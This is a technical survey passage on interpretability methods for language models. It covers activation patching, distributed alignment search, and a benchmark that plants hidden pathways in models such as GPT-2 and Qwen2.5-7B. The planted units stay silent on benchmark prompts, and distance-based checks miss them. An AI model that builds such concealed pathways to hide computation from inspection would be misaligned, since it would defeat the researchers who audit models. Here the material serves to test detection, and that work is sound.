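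To show this, they apply the test to h₃ in the copying network. They split its direction, (0, 0, 1), into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which doesn't affect the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. Patching h₃ from x = 5 into x = 1 raises the output from 1 to 5, but by their calculation, patching the second part alone raises it only to 1.8, a fifth of the full increase. The test would therefore reject the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider correct.

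That figure depends on leaving the second part at its reduced length of 0.45. The patching formula requires a direction of length 1, so Makelov and colleagues rescale the second part to that length. Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that rescaling would make the gap larger, but it removes the gap and returns the output to 5.

In the toy example, the supposedly illusory direction also passes the rescaled test. The network has a single output, so every direction that affects it has the same readable part once rescaled. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect and h₃ keeps 20%, when h₃ should keep more. Wu and colleagues are right that the test cannot identify the bad direction here, but GPT-2's output matrix reads 768 dimensions, so this failure does not carry over to the IOI result.

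Their objections to the experiments are stronger. They reproduced the IOI figures closely: patching flipped about 4% of answers for the MLP and 70% for the residual stream. They interpret the 4% as a failure to find any relevant structure. They also warn that the logit difference can fall by a large percentage when behaviour hardly changes. If the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50% and the answer stays the same.

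Makelov and colleagues had already defended their score in the original paper. Four heads write the signal about name order and three do most of the reading, so one component may matter without being able to flip the answer alone. The original logit difference was also large, at about 3.3, so removing 46.7% of it would substantially cut the odds in favour of the right name, from roughly 27 to 1 to about 6 to 1. Results from Wu and colleagues support this defence. When they trained a direction on any single head in layer 8, it flipped 0% of answers, even for the two heads that Wang and colleagues had identified as carriers of the signal, so a low flip rate cannot show that a component is irrelevant.

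Wu and colleagues object that each direction in the factual recall experiments was trained and tested on the same pair of facts. A direction that only has to produce one known answer may reveal little about how the model recalls facts in general. Makelov and colleagues themselves suggest in the conference version that the effect is strongest when training overfits a small data set. Testing on new facts would be a reasonable safeguard, but it may not be enough, because the IOI direction worked on new sentences and still relied on the ignored part.

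### What the dispute turns on

The two groups largely agree about the layer 8 MLP. Wu and colleagues conclude that it carries hardly any information about name order, and Makelov and colleagues conclude that it plays no significant part in the task. They disagree about whether a direction in that layer's MLP that shifts the output counts as a discovery about the network or a product of the search.

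Whether a patch gives the right answer for the wrong reason depends partly on which units an explanation may use. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that if we rotate the axes of the copying network, the illusory direction carries the whole signal and h₃ becomes a mixture of a disconnected and a dormant direction. The arithmetic doesn't determine which axes are correct. Similarly, the MLP in GPT-2 might contain two meaningful subspaces whose effects normally cancel, in which case a patch along one of them would reveal its contribution.

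Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely because the same cancellation would have to occur in almost every MLP between two communicating components. They also argue that heads and MLPs do different kinds of work, which is a reason to treat each as a separate unit. The random-weights result favours their view because it shows that a direction with this effect can exist without any learned mechanism in the layer. The patch is therefore poor evidence for the natural-mechanism claim that GPT-2 uses this MLP to pass on name order. The response claim that patching the direction cuts the logit difference by almost half is true under either interpretation.

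It is less clear how often the illusion would fool a careful researcher. The IOI direction seldom flipped the answer, and each factual recall direction had to work on only one pair of facts. Neither experiment produced a direction that flips most answers on new inputs but stops working without the part that later layers ignore, which would be more worrying.

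## Test whether the effect depends on unnatural computation

Patching a real network shows whether its answer changes, but not whether the change came through a hidden pathway. To check a method that is supposed to tell the difference, researchers need known examples of changes that did and didn't come through one. Liu and Chen created such examples by planting hidden pathways in four pretrained language models (GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B). They could then switch the pathways off and see which interventions' effects had depended on them.

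### Planting a pathway

The benchmark has two tasks. In the agreement task, the model continues a phrase such as "The keys near the cabinet" with "is" or "are". In the gender task, it continues a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she".

A planted unit reads the input to one MLP at the last token, two or four layers after the intervention site. It computes

a = max(0, u · x − b)

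where x is the MLP's input, u is a direction of length one and b is a threshold. Liu and Chen calculate u · x for every benchmark prompt and set b slightly above the largest value. The unit therefore outputs exactly 0 on every benchmark prompt, and the model answers as it did before.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that u · x has a standard deviation of 1 and never exceeds 5 on the benchmark, and that b is 5.3. An intervention that pushes u · x to 6.3 makes the unit output 1. Liu and Chen scale the unit's effect so that pushing u · x one standard deviation past the threshold moves the logit difference by about 3.

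Each modified model has 24 planted units. Half of them read directions along which natural activations vary a lot, so an intervention can trigger them by going too far in a familiar direction. The other half read directions along which natural activations barely vary. The pathways come in four families, which differ in where the units send their output:

| Family | Where the output goes | What is unnatural when the pathway is active |
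|---|---|---|
| Silent | Straight into the residual stream | New units that are otherwise always 0 |
| Hijack | One existing MLP neuron | That neuron's value |
| Distributed | 64 existing neurons | The values of those neurons |
| In-range | 128 existing neurons, each kept within its natural range | Only the combination of values |

The silent, hijack and distributed families are unit-visible, meaning that individual units leave their natural range when the pathway is active.

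Switching the pathways off shows how much each intervention depended on them. If a successful intervention then fails, it was a wrong-mechanism success. Liu and Chen also use a looser label, pathway-dominated, for interventions that get more than half of their margin from the pathways. For example, an intervention whose margin is 4 with the pathways on and 1 with them off is pathway-dominated, but it isn't a wrong-mechanism success because it still succeeds with them off.

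They tested full patches, mean-difference patches of varying strength and several forms of DAS. They ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 combinations of model, task, site, pathway family and other settings. Some configurations had no planted pathways, for comparison.

### Why distance from natural states fails

Liu and Chen evaluate each detection method by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the method gives a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one. A perfect method has an AUROC of 1, and guessing has an AUROC of 0.5. For example, suppose two wrong-mechanism successes are at distances 1 and 4 from the natural states, and three genuine successes are at 2, 3 and 5. The wrong-mechanism success is farther away in two of the six possible pairs, so distance has an AUROC of 0.33.

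On the gender task, nearest-neighbour and local PCA distances scored between 0.21 and 0.46 for every model and pathway family, so wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to the natural states than genuine successes were. Neither distance scored above 0.62 on either task.

Liu and Chen suggest that a pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change flip the answer, while genuine successes often need a larger change. Suppose flipping an answer takes a shift of 10 in the logit difference, and the normal route supplies a shift of 2 per unit of distance. A genuine success then needs a distance of 5. If a pathway adds 6, the normal route only has to supply the remaining 4, which takes a distance of 2.

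The same distances were better at identifying pathway-dominated interventions among all interventions, with AUROCs from 0.53 to 0.84, probably because larger changes trigger pathways more often and many small changes do nothing. Looking only at successes excludes those ineffective small changes, which makes distance much less informative. Researchers usually interpret successes, so a small distance is little reassurance about a patch that worked.

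Distance thresholds also produce false positives. In a small network with ten classes, Liu and Chen set each threshold to flag 90% of the interventions that depended on a planted pathway. The same thresholds flagged 93% to 100% of changes that later layers ignored.

Grant and colleagues had proposed a more elaborate check, which isolates the unnatural part of an intervened state, adds it to natural states and measures how much the output changes. This check did much better in the small network, where it flagged only 4% of the ignored changes. In the language models, its AUROC among successes ranged from 0.23 to 0.87.

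### Hidden-Pathway Contribution

Liu and Chen's own test, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), looks at what happens after the site. It measures how much of the decision disappears when later neurons have to stay within their natural ranges:

1. Run the model on natural prompts and group the runs by answer. For each MLP neuron after the site, record the range that covers 99.8% of its values at the last token in each group.
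2. Run the intervention and note the answer and its margin, which is the logit difference in favour of that answer.
3. Run the intervention again, but clamp every recorded neuron to its range for that answer. Any value outside the range moves to the nearest end of it. Work layer by layer, so that later layers compute from the clamped values.
4. Divide the margin lost by the median margin on natural prompts. If the margin did not fall, the score is 0.

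In symbols, with m for the margin,

HPC = max(0, m − m_clamped) / m_natural

If the margin is 5 under the intervention and 0.5 in the clamped run, and the median natural margin is 4, then HPC is (5 − 0.5) / 4, or about 1.1.

The two unnatural patched states in Grant and colleagues' small circuit show why this test can work where distance fails. In case 1, clamping the third unit to its natural value of 0 removes the whole score, and the answer goes back to class B. In case 2, the first unit already has a natural value, so clamping changes nothing. A change that has no effect on any later layer also has an HPC of 0.

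The table gives AUROCs among successful interventions. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest result across the four models and, where there are several, across pathway families.

| Method | Unit-visible, gender | Unit-visible, agreement | In-range, gender | In-range, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.21–0.44 | 0.22–0.62 | 0.25–0.46 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Local PCA distance | 0.21–0.43 | 0.22–0.62 | 0.25–0.46 | 0.20–0.54 |
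| Mahalanobis distance | 0.32–0.73 | 0.28–0.82 | 0.40–0.60 | 0.30–0.68 |
| HPC | 0.82–0.94 | 0.88–1.00 | 0.39–0.70 | 0.63–0.94 |
| HPC with local projection | 0.82–0.93 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.48–0.85 | 0.75–0.90 |

HPC scored 0.82 to 1.00 on unit-visible pathways, but the benchmark is biased towards it there. A silent unit's natural range contains only 0, so clamping the unit to that range turns it off, which is almost the same operation that produced the label. The hijack and distributed families are a somewhat harder test. On these, a stricter version of HPC that clamps only neurons that are almost never active on natural prompts scored 0.51 to 0.77.

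The GPT-2 results are also less stable than they appear in the table. On the gender task, HPC scored 0.83 to 0.87 on unit-visible pathways when Liu and Chen averaged over configurations, but 0.68 to 0.77 when they pooled the interventions. When they repeated one configuration on different hardware, wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66 and the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.76.

In-range pathways are the more informative test, and on the three larger models HPC scored only 0.39 to 0.70. Clamping each neuron to its own range can miss unnatural combinations of values. For example, two neurons might each vary between 0 and 1 on real inputs but always add up to 1. A later unit that computes max(0, n₁ + n₂ − 1) is then always silent on real inputs. Setting both neurons to 1 switches that unit on, and clamping doesn't prevent this because 1 is within each neuron's range.

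Liu and Chen tried to fix this by projecting each layer's activations onto a surface fitted through the 30 nearest natural activations with the same answer, and then clamping. In the example, this moves the neurons from (1, 1) to (0.5, 0.5), and the later unit no longer activates. With this projection, HPC scored 0.73 to 0.85 on in-range pathways in both Pythia models and on agreement in Qwen2.5-7B. On gender, it scored only 0.48 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.57 in GPT-2. A researcher who gets a low HPC score therefore can't rule out a pathway made of ordinary values in an unusual combination.

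Anyone using HPC should also run it on natural prompts as a baseline, because clamping would alter about six neurons per layer even in an ordinary run. A range that covers 99.8% of values leaves out 1 in 500, and each MLP layer of GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons.

### What DAS finds when a pathway is available

DAS training doesn't penalise reaching the expected answer by an unnatural route. Liu and Chen trained DAS on models that already contained unit-visible pathways. On the gender task, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes were pathway-dominated, depending on the model and family.

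The experiments by Makelov and colleagues had not produced a direction that flipped most answers on new inputs while depending on a hidden pathway. Here, DAS found such a direction in GPT-2 with silent pathways. It succeeded on 91% of held-out gender prompts, and about 90% of those successes were pathway-dominated. High interchange intervention accuracy on new prompts is therefore not enough to show that a direction belongs to the model's normal mechanism.

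DAS relied less on the pathways when the normal route was easier to use. In GPT-2, which has a strong natural signal for agreement, at most 7% of DAS successes were pathway-dominated. The share was 17% to 26% in Pythia-1.4B, 46% to 47% in Pythia-6.9B, and 47% to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B.

A direction can also trigger a pathway that did not exist when the direction was trained. Liu and Chen trained DAS directions on the original models, then applied them to the modified models at up to four times the usual strength. When the pathways were unit-visible, 31% to 77% of successes on the gender task were pathway-dominated.

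They also tested restricted DAS, which cannot use the 32 directions along which activations at the site vary most, or the direction that DAS found in the original model. If the excluded directions contain the whole natural signal, any success must come from something other than that signal. On the gender task, restricted DAS still succeeded on 8% to 26% of prompts with unit-visible pathways, and 76% to 100% of those successes were pathway-dominated.

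In the Pythia models, only 20% to 51% of restricted successes on agreement were pathway-dominated. The natural signal probably extends beyond the 32 excluded directions. If so, success under restriction does not by itself show a hidden pathway.

These percentages describe how DAS behaves when a usable pathway exists. They do not measure how often real networks contain one, because Liu and Chen set the strength of the pathways. In-range pathways, which were harder to use, accounted for only 6% to 25% of DAS successes on the gender task.

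### Unmodified models

Liu and Chen then applied HPC to the original models and added the IOI task for all but Pythia-1.4B. They flagged a success if its HPC was above 1, meaning that clamping removed more than a typical natural margin. They flagged at most 0.8% of successes in any model and task for full patches, mean-difference patches and ordinary DAS.

Restricted DAS results varied by model. In Pythia-6.9B, it succeeded on 24% to 33% of prompts, depending on the task, when only the most variable direction and the original DAS direction were excluded. None of those 2,232 successes was flagged. This fits Wu and colleagues' view that a genuine representation can spread over many directions.

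In Qwen2.5-7B, the same test on agreement flagged 49 of 154 successes (about 32%). Excluding the four most variable directions changed this to 47 of 155 (about 30%). All the flagged cases came from the last token at layer 20 and involved neurons that are active on natural prompts but were pushed outside their usual range by the intervention. At the same token and layer, HPC flagged no full patches and only 2 of 808 successes from ordinary DAS.

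As a positive control, Liu and Chen applied the same cut-off to wrong-mechanism successes in the modified models. It caught 80% to 94% of those that used unit-visible pathways, but at most 2.6% of those that used in-range pathways. The low rates are therefore good evidence that standard interventions on these tasks seldom rely on individual MLP neurons outside their range, but almost no evidence about whether they rely on unusual combinations.

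The Qwen2.5-7B cases are harder to interpret, because the control measures how many wrong-mechanism successes the cut-off flags, not how many flagged successes used the wrong mechanism. A smaller experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B with hijack pathways gives some idea of the second number. HPC was above 1 for 283 of 447 successes, but only 116 successes failed when Liu and Chen switched the pathways off, so at least 167 of the flagged interventions would have given the same answer without the pathways.

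This can happen because HPC divides the lost margin by a natural margin rather than by the intervention's own margin. If the natural margin is 4, an intervention whose margin falls from 12 to 6 after clamping has an HPC of 1.5 even though its answer survives, while one whose margin falls from 3 to -0.5 has an HPC of about 0.9 even though its answer changes. The flagged cases in Qwen2.5-7B had larger margins than full patches at the same site, so they could lose more without changing the answer. Researchers who use HPC should report both the score and whether the answer survives clamping.

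The natural ranges come from the same templated prompts that Liu and Chen intervened on. Liu and Chen note that separate prompts would be a stricter reference. The flagged cases therefore count against a claim about how the model handles these prompts, but not necessarily against a claim about agreement in general.

### Routes through attention

HPC clamps only MLP neurons, and only at the last token. In Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B, Liu and Chen analysed only about every second MLP layer after the site. The effect of an intervention at an earlier token can reach the last token only through attention, so it could travel by an unusual route that HPC doesn't test.

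*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) provides evidence that this gap matters. It compares the effect of a DAS direction with the effect of patching the whole state at the same site. Part of a state can have a larger effect than the whole if the rest normally pushes the output the other way. For instance, if the output is 3h₁ − 2h₂ and the source input raises both activations by 1, patching both activations raises the output by 1, while patching h₁ alone raises it by 3. Training that rewards a larger effect favours directions like h₁.

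They compared the two effects in six small unmodified models, at every site the input change reached. Patching with DAS had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. At 4,300 sites, DAS changed the output even though patching the whole state had no significant positive effect, either alone or together with another part of the sentence. These effects were mostly small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the entire input.

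Much of the excess depended on changes in attention. Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the patches with every later attention pattern (the weights that each head gives to earlier positions) frozen at its original values. This removed 58% of the total excess, and 75% of the total DAS effect at the 4,300 sites. Patching the whole state with attention frozen kept 90% of its effect, so freezing attention does not disable every patch.

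In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B classifies the film review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it." Patching the whole state at "cherished" in layer 10 shifted the answer about 9% as much as replacing the entire review did. Patching only the DAS direction shifted it 86% as much, but this fell to 9% when attention was frozen. The DAS patch had increased the last token's attention to "cherished" more than patching the whole state did.

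If patching a direction has a larger effect than patching the whole state, that doesn't prove a hidden pathway is involved. In the example with 3h₁ − 2h₂, both activations affect the output on real inputs. It is more suspicious when a direction has an effect at a site where the whole state has none, and Tanyel and Ayvaz advise against treating that effect as evidence that the network uses the site. Equal effects don't prove that the mechanism is normal either. In the copying network that Makelov and colleagues built, the misleading direction has exactly the same effect as the whole state. The comparison is still worth making because it needs no training and at most five patched runs per pair of prompts.

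### Self-repair

Clamping a neuron is itself an intervention, and later layers may respond to it. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that ablating one attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter model could make a later attention layer contribute more to the answer. Some late MLPs that normally lower the score of the model's top answer also lowered it less. Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair.

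In a well-known case from the IOI task, backup heads take over when the name movers are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the three main name movers together with eight backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measures self-repair by comparing a head's direct effect with the drop in the correct token's logit when the head is ablated. The direct effect is what the head's output adds to that logit without passing through later components. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3. In their experiments on ordinary text, self-repair was usually incomplete, varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes more than replaced the removed effect.

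Part of the repair happens without any backup component. Before the final layer computes the logits, the model divides the residual stream by its overall size. If an ablation shrinks the stream, the model divides by a smaller number, so everything that remains has a larger effect on the logits. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to this.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensating components do not switch on after an ablation, because they were already working against the ablated component. They varied the signal in one or two important neurons by a dose λ, where 1 is the normal signal, 0 is no signal and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer. The contribution of a later component then followed a straight line,

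E(λ) = own + γλ

Suppose own = 1 and γ = −3. A component then contributes −2 normally and +1 when the signal is gone. It would look like a backup that had just switched on, although its rule never changed. Of 81 later components in four models, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at intermediate doses fairly well.

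The two accounts have different implications for the overlap problem. A backup that is inactive on real inputs and starts working after an ablation is a hidden pathway by definition, whereas a component that always opposes the signal is part of the normal mechanism, and the ablation only changes how strongly it acts. In the IOI circuit, Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they could test followed the line, all with negative slopes, so some apparent backups may not be hidden pathways.

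Self-repair makes HPC too low when later layers replace the margin that clamping removes. Liu and Chen warn that it can also make HPC too high. This might happen if an intervention damages the normal route and later neurons leave their usual range to compensate. Clamping would stop the repair, and the lost margin would look like dependence on a shortcut.

The comparison Rushing and Nanda use for ablation can serve as a warning sign here. Suppose clamping lowers the neurons' direct contribution to the margin by 4, but the margin falls by only 1. Later layers have then made up the other 3, and HPC may badly understate how much the decision depended on those neurons. The gap is not an exact correction, because it also includes any normal use of the same neurons by later layers.

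## Check how the effect changes with distance and context

A single patch measures the effect of one replacement value in one context. A smaller change at the same site, or the same change on another prompt, might have a quite different effect. An experimenter can check for both by running more patches. Statisticians have studied why variation with the size of the change is a problem when the replacement value is far from the data.

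### Why good models disagree far from the data

In *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, the political scientists King and Zeng (2006) ask how far a researcher can trust a model beyond the data it was fitted to. A model fitted to US data could estimate how much a president's approval would fall if inflation rose by 2 percentage points. The same model will produce an answer for a rise of 200 points, but that answer depends mostly on the type of curve the researcher chose.

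Suppose, as a constructed illustration, that x lies between 0 and 1 throughout the data, and that two models predict

g₁(x) = x and g₂(x) = x + 0.1x(1 − x)

Within the data, the predictions never differ by more than 0.025, so noisy observations could hardly distinguish the models. At x = 10, the first predicts 10 and the second predicts 1. A confidence interval from either model would not reveal this disagreement, because it is calculated as if that model were right.

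King and Zeng prove that the possible disagreement grows with distance. Let X* be a point at the centre of the data where the two models agree, and suppose that their slopes never exceed L₁ and L₂. Moving from X* to x changes the first prediction by at most L₁ times the distance and the second by at most L₂ times the distance, so

|g₁(x) − g₂(x)| ≤ (L₁ + L₂) · ‖x − X*‖

This is only an upper limit. Two models may still agree far from the data, and steep ones may disagree close to it.

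A lack of overlap between the groups in a treatment study can cause what King and Zeng call extrapolation bias. Dropping the people who have no counterpart in the other group avoids this bias but changes the population the estimate applies to.

### The convex-hull test

King and Zeng count a prediction as extrapolation if it concerns a point outside the convex hull of the data. To test a point x against data points x₁, …, xₙ, they look for weights that satisfy

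w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ = x, with every wᵢ ≥ 0 and w₁ + … + wₙ = 1

Standard linear programming software can determine whether such weights exist without computing the hull, which would be impractical with many variables.

King and Zeng applied the test to 5,814 records, each describing one country in one year, and asked what would happen if every full democracy were an autocracy and every autocracy a full democracy. Only 28.4% of the switched cases were inside the hull. Poland as an autocracy in 1990 was inside, but Canada as an autocracy in 1996 was not. Because a hull can contain large empty regions, they also recommend measuring how many real cases lie near the counterfactual case.

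The test is much less useful in high dimensions. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. When d is large, a new point almost certainly falls outside the convex hull of the earlier points unless there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d of them. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so the formula gives over 10¹¹² points.

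For real activations, which don't fill a ball, the relevant dimension is that of the smallest flat space containing them. Even so, Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in the activations of a trained image network. Using randomly chosen activation coordinates, they checked whether test images fell inside the hull of the training images. With 10 coordinates, 90% to 95% of test images fell inside, depending on the data set. With 30, the share was 14% for handwritten digits and at most 1% for two sets of photographs.

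These test images were ordinary inputs, so failing the hull test is weak evidence that an intervened state is unnatural. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) calls the test useless when there are more dimensions than data points. The test can still help an analyst who chooses a few directions in advance and compares the result with results for held-out natural states.

### When the network is the fitted function

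This work applies to patching only by analogy, because King and Zeng studied models fitted to social data. A political scientist doesn't know which curve is correct at a distant point, but an experimenter can run the network there. A later reply to critics, *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, recommends distance checks when researchers are unsure of the function's form. That reason does not apply to response claims about a network, because the network's function is known exactly.

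Natural-mechanism claims are still uncertain, but in a different way. Training shapes a network through its outputs on real inputs and does not directly constrain most intervened states. Two networks can therefore compute the same thing on every natural state and behave differently on other states, as g₁ and g₂ nearly do.

The earlier network with two equal units and its simpler version, y = a, are such a pair. Patching a alone can reveal which of them the experimenter has, but the two networks behave identically on real inputs.

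### Attribution patching as linear extrapolation

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component. Attribution patching avoids this by estimating the effects from slopes. In the form that Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, use, the estimated change in the score f when h′ replaces the activation h is

(h′ − h) · ∇f(h)

Here ∇f(h) is the gradient, the rate at which the score changes with each coordinate of h. Two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes all the gradients together, give estimates for every component.

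The method extends the slope at h in a straight line to h′, so its estimate is inaccurate if the slope changes between them. *AtP* (2024) gives attention as an example. When only one earlier position varies, its attention weight is an S-shaped function of a matching score. Suppose the score falls from 6 to −6 (invented numbers). The weight drops from 0.998 to 0.002, but the straight-line estimate is a drop of only 0.03 because the curve is nearly flat at 6.

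Syed and colleagues compared estimated and exact effects on a Python documentation completion task. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the exact effects (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large on average. In the most extreme case, the effect levelled off as they gradually moved the activation towards its corrupted value, so extrapolating from the initial slope overestimated the effect.

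Much of the error in attribution patching comes from computation after the patched component. In *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026), Zhang and Wang compared the curvature of the whole network's response to a change in a neuron with the curvature of that neuron's activation function. The network's curvature was 2 to 66 times the activation function's, and the two were almost uncorrelated. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tested one possible cause, LayerNorm, which rescales the residual stream before each layer. Removing it from GPT-2 small did not make attribution patching more accurate.

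Zhang and Wang correct the straight line by adding a quadratic term,

½ δᵀHδ

where δ = h′ − h and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the score. On IOI in GPT-2 small, head 11 in layer 4 had a true effect of 0.765, the seventh largest. The linear estimate was 0.174, which ranked it 27th. A researcher who checked only the top 20 estimates with exact patches would have missed it. The quadratic term raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

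A quadratic curve can also extrapolate worse than a straight line. On IOI in Pythia-410M, adding the quadratic term increased the error for the five most important components from 22% to 47% of the range of true effects. Splitting the move into five shorter ones and recalculating the slope and curvature each time reduced the error to 18%. Zhang and Wang could measure these errors by running the exact patches, a check unavailable to a political scientist choosing between two curves.

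Averaging over more prompts doesn't necessarily remove the error. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that a component's errors tend to recur across prompts, mostly with the same sign. They measured the errors exactly on some prompts and used them to correct the average estimates on others, which cut the error in those averages by 75% to 79% on factual completion.

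### The effect depends on the rest of the network

Heimersheim and Nanda used "and" and "or" circuits to show that noising and denoising can give different results. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that this difference is an interaction effect, the part of a component's measured effect that depends on the state of the rest of the network. Measuring it takes four runs: clean, corrupted, noised (the clean run with the component's corrupted value) and denoised (the corrupted run with the component's clean value).

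Writing each run's name for its score, they define

pure indirect effect = denoised − corrupted

natural indirect effect = clean − noised

interaction = clean − noised − denoised + corrupted

The natural indirect effect is therefore the pure indirect effect plus the interaction. (Terminology varies here. Judea Pearl, who introduced the natural indirect effect, used that name for what they call the pure one.)

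Suppose a component outputs m, everything that bypasses it contributes r, and later layers compute the score y = m + 2r + 3mr. Both m and r are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt. The clean score is 6, the corrupted score is 0, the noised score is 2 and the denoised score is 1. The pure effect is 1, which is what the component adds by itself. The natural effect is 4, because the component adds another 3, the interaction, when r is also 1.

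Vaidyanathan and colleagues also derive a limit on the size of the interaction:

|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · C

Here δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, δ_B is the change in everything that bypasses it, and C is the greatest curvature of the later computation in the region between the four states. Curvature determines how much the slope for one input changes as another input moves. In the example, both distances are 1 and the curvature is 3, so the interaction is as large as the limit allows. If the later computation is linear, C is 0 and there is no interaction, however far apart the prompts are.

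They then ranked attention heads by each effect and measured how well the rankings agreed, with 1 for identical rankings:

| Task | Model | How the corrupted prompt differs | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | GPT-2 small | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | The two names trade places | 0.919 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | New names, none repeated | 0.509 |
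| IOI | GPT-2 medium | New names, none repeated | 0.15 |

The rankings agree best when the prompts are most alike, as expected from the limit. Tests on artificial models may miss the problem. Of 129 small transformers compiled from known programs for a benchmark, 99 had almost no interaction at any component.

### Interactions in the indirect object circuit

With new, unrepeated names in the corrupted prompt, head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small had the largest pure effect of all 144 heads. This head is one of the name movers. Restoring it in a corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.575 on average. Corrupting it in a clean run lowered the logit difference by only 0.294, because the interaction was −2.281:

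2.575 − 2.281 = 0.294

The head ranked only 12th on that measure, so a researcher who used noising alone could badly underestimate its importance. This is consistent with Mueller's warning about overdetermination.

Denoising misses different heads, such as head 5 in layer 5, which helps detect the repeated name. This head had a natural effect of 1.082 but a pure effect of only 0.020. The corrupted prompt has no repeated name, so restoring this head alone gives later heads little usable information. The interaction helps show which conditions a head's contribution requires, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues advise against treating it as an error to remove.

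The effect of patching several heads together also depends on interactions between them. Replacing the outputs of all 26 heads in the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but replacing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Replacing just the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by about 1.08 when the circuit had already been replaced. These heads help the model when the circuit is working and push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is disrupted.

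Poor joint support could contribute to this reversal, although the experiment did not test for it. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced only the circuit, the other heads received a mixture of information from two prompts, whereas when they replaced all 144 heads, every head's output came from the same corrupted prompt.

A single head's interaction does not identify the other components involved. Replacing the name movers changed the effects of three backup heads by at most 0.02, even though those heads had negative interactions, which might suggest that they duplicate the name movers' work. For another backup head, the same replacement increased the effect from 0.05 to 0.31. Finding such pairs requires patching the two components separately and together.

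### Distance, interaction and support are different things

An interaction alone does not show that a state is unnatural. In the example with y = m + 2r + 3mr, suppose real inputs produce all four combinations of m and r. Every patched state is then natural, but the interaction is still 3. The table compares this case with three other constructed ones. In the last two, the clean prompt gives m = r = 4 and the corrupted prompt gives m = r = 1.

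| Later computation | Natural states | Distance the patch moves m | Patched states natural? | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m + r | m and r are each 0 or 100, in any combination | 100 | Yes | 0 |
| m + 2r + 3mr | m and r are each 0 or 1, in any combination | 1 | Yes | 3 |
| m | m and r are equal, from 1 to 5 | 3 | No | 0 |
| m + 10 · max(0, \|m − r\| − 1) | m and r are equal, from 1 to 5 | 3 | No | −40 |

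A large interaction is a reason to describe the context in which a component matters. It is a reason to doubt a claim about the model's natural mechanism only if there is separate evidence that the interaction arises from unnatural computation. An interaction of zero does not show that the patched states lie within the support of the model's natural activations.

### Move the replacement value in steps

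Experimenters can examine all three together by approaching the replacement value gradually. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) provides a model for this. It replaces an activation with 50 evenly spaced mixtures of its values on two prompts and plots how far the output moves. Adding a support check and a second direction gives the following procedure:

1. Write h + λ(h′ − h) at the site, with λ rising from 0 to 1 in about 20 steps, and plot the score at each step.
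2. Draw the straight line that attribution patching predicts from the slope at λ = 0.
3. Make the same plot for denoising, starting from the corrupted run and moving the component towards its clean value. The difference between the full noising and denoising effects is the interaction.
4. At each step, measure the distance of the site and its context together from natural states. Mark where it exceeds the distances of held-out natural states.
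5. Repeat this on other prompts and templates, and keep the individual curves as well as the average.

For the earlier network with two equal units, suppose that a = b = 4 and the experimenter lowers a to 1:

| Value of a | 4 | 3.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 4 | 3.5 | 3 | 7.5 | 12 | 16.5 | 21 |

The output first falls with a, as it would on real inputs, then rises sharply once the units differ by more than 1. The full patch changes the output by +17, whereas the straight line from the starting point predicts −3. The straight line is wrong about the patch's effect, but it is better evidence than the patch of how the network uses a on real inputs.

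That isn't always true, because a sudden change in slope can be part of the normal mechanism, as in the attention example. The change is more suspicious if it appears just as the steps leave the support. The experimenter can then apply Liu and Chen's clamping test on either side of the bend to see whether neurons outside their natural ranges are responsible. A curve that stays smooth beyond the support makes a hidden pathway less likely but doesn't rule one out, since a pathway could switch on gradually.

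The intermediate steps can also be less natural than the final one. The feature h from earlier examples is always +1 or −1, and a later unit responds only when h is near 0. Moving h from +1 to −1 in steps turns this unit on around the midpoint and off again before the end. This temporary response is a reason to doubt results at the intermediate values, but not the result of the full patch.

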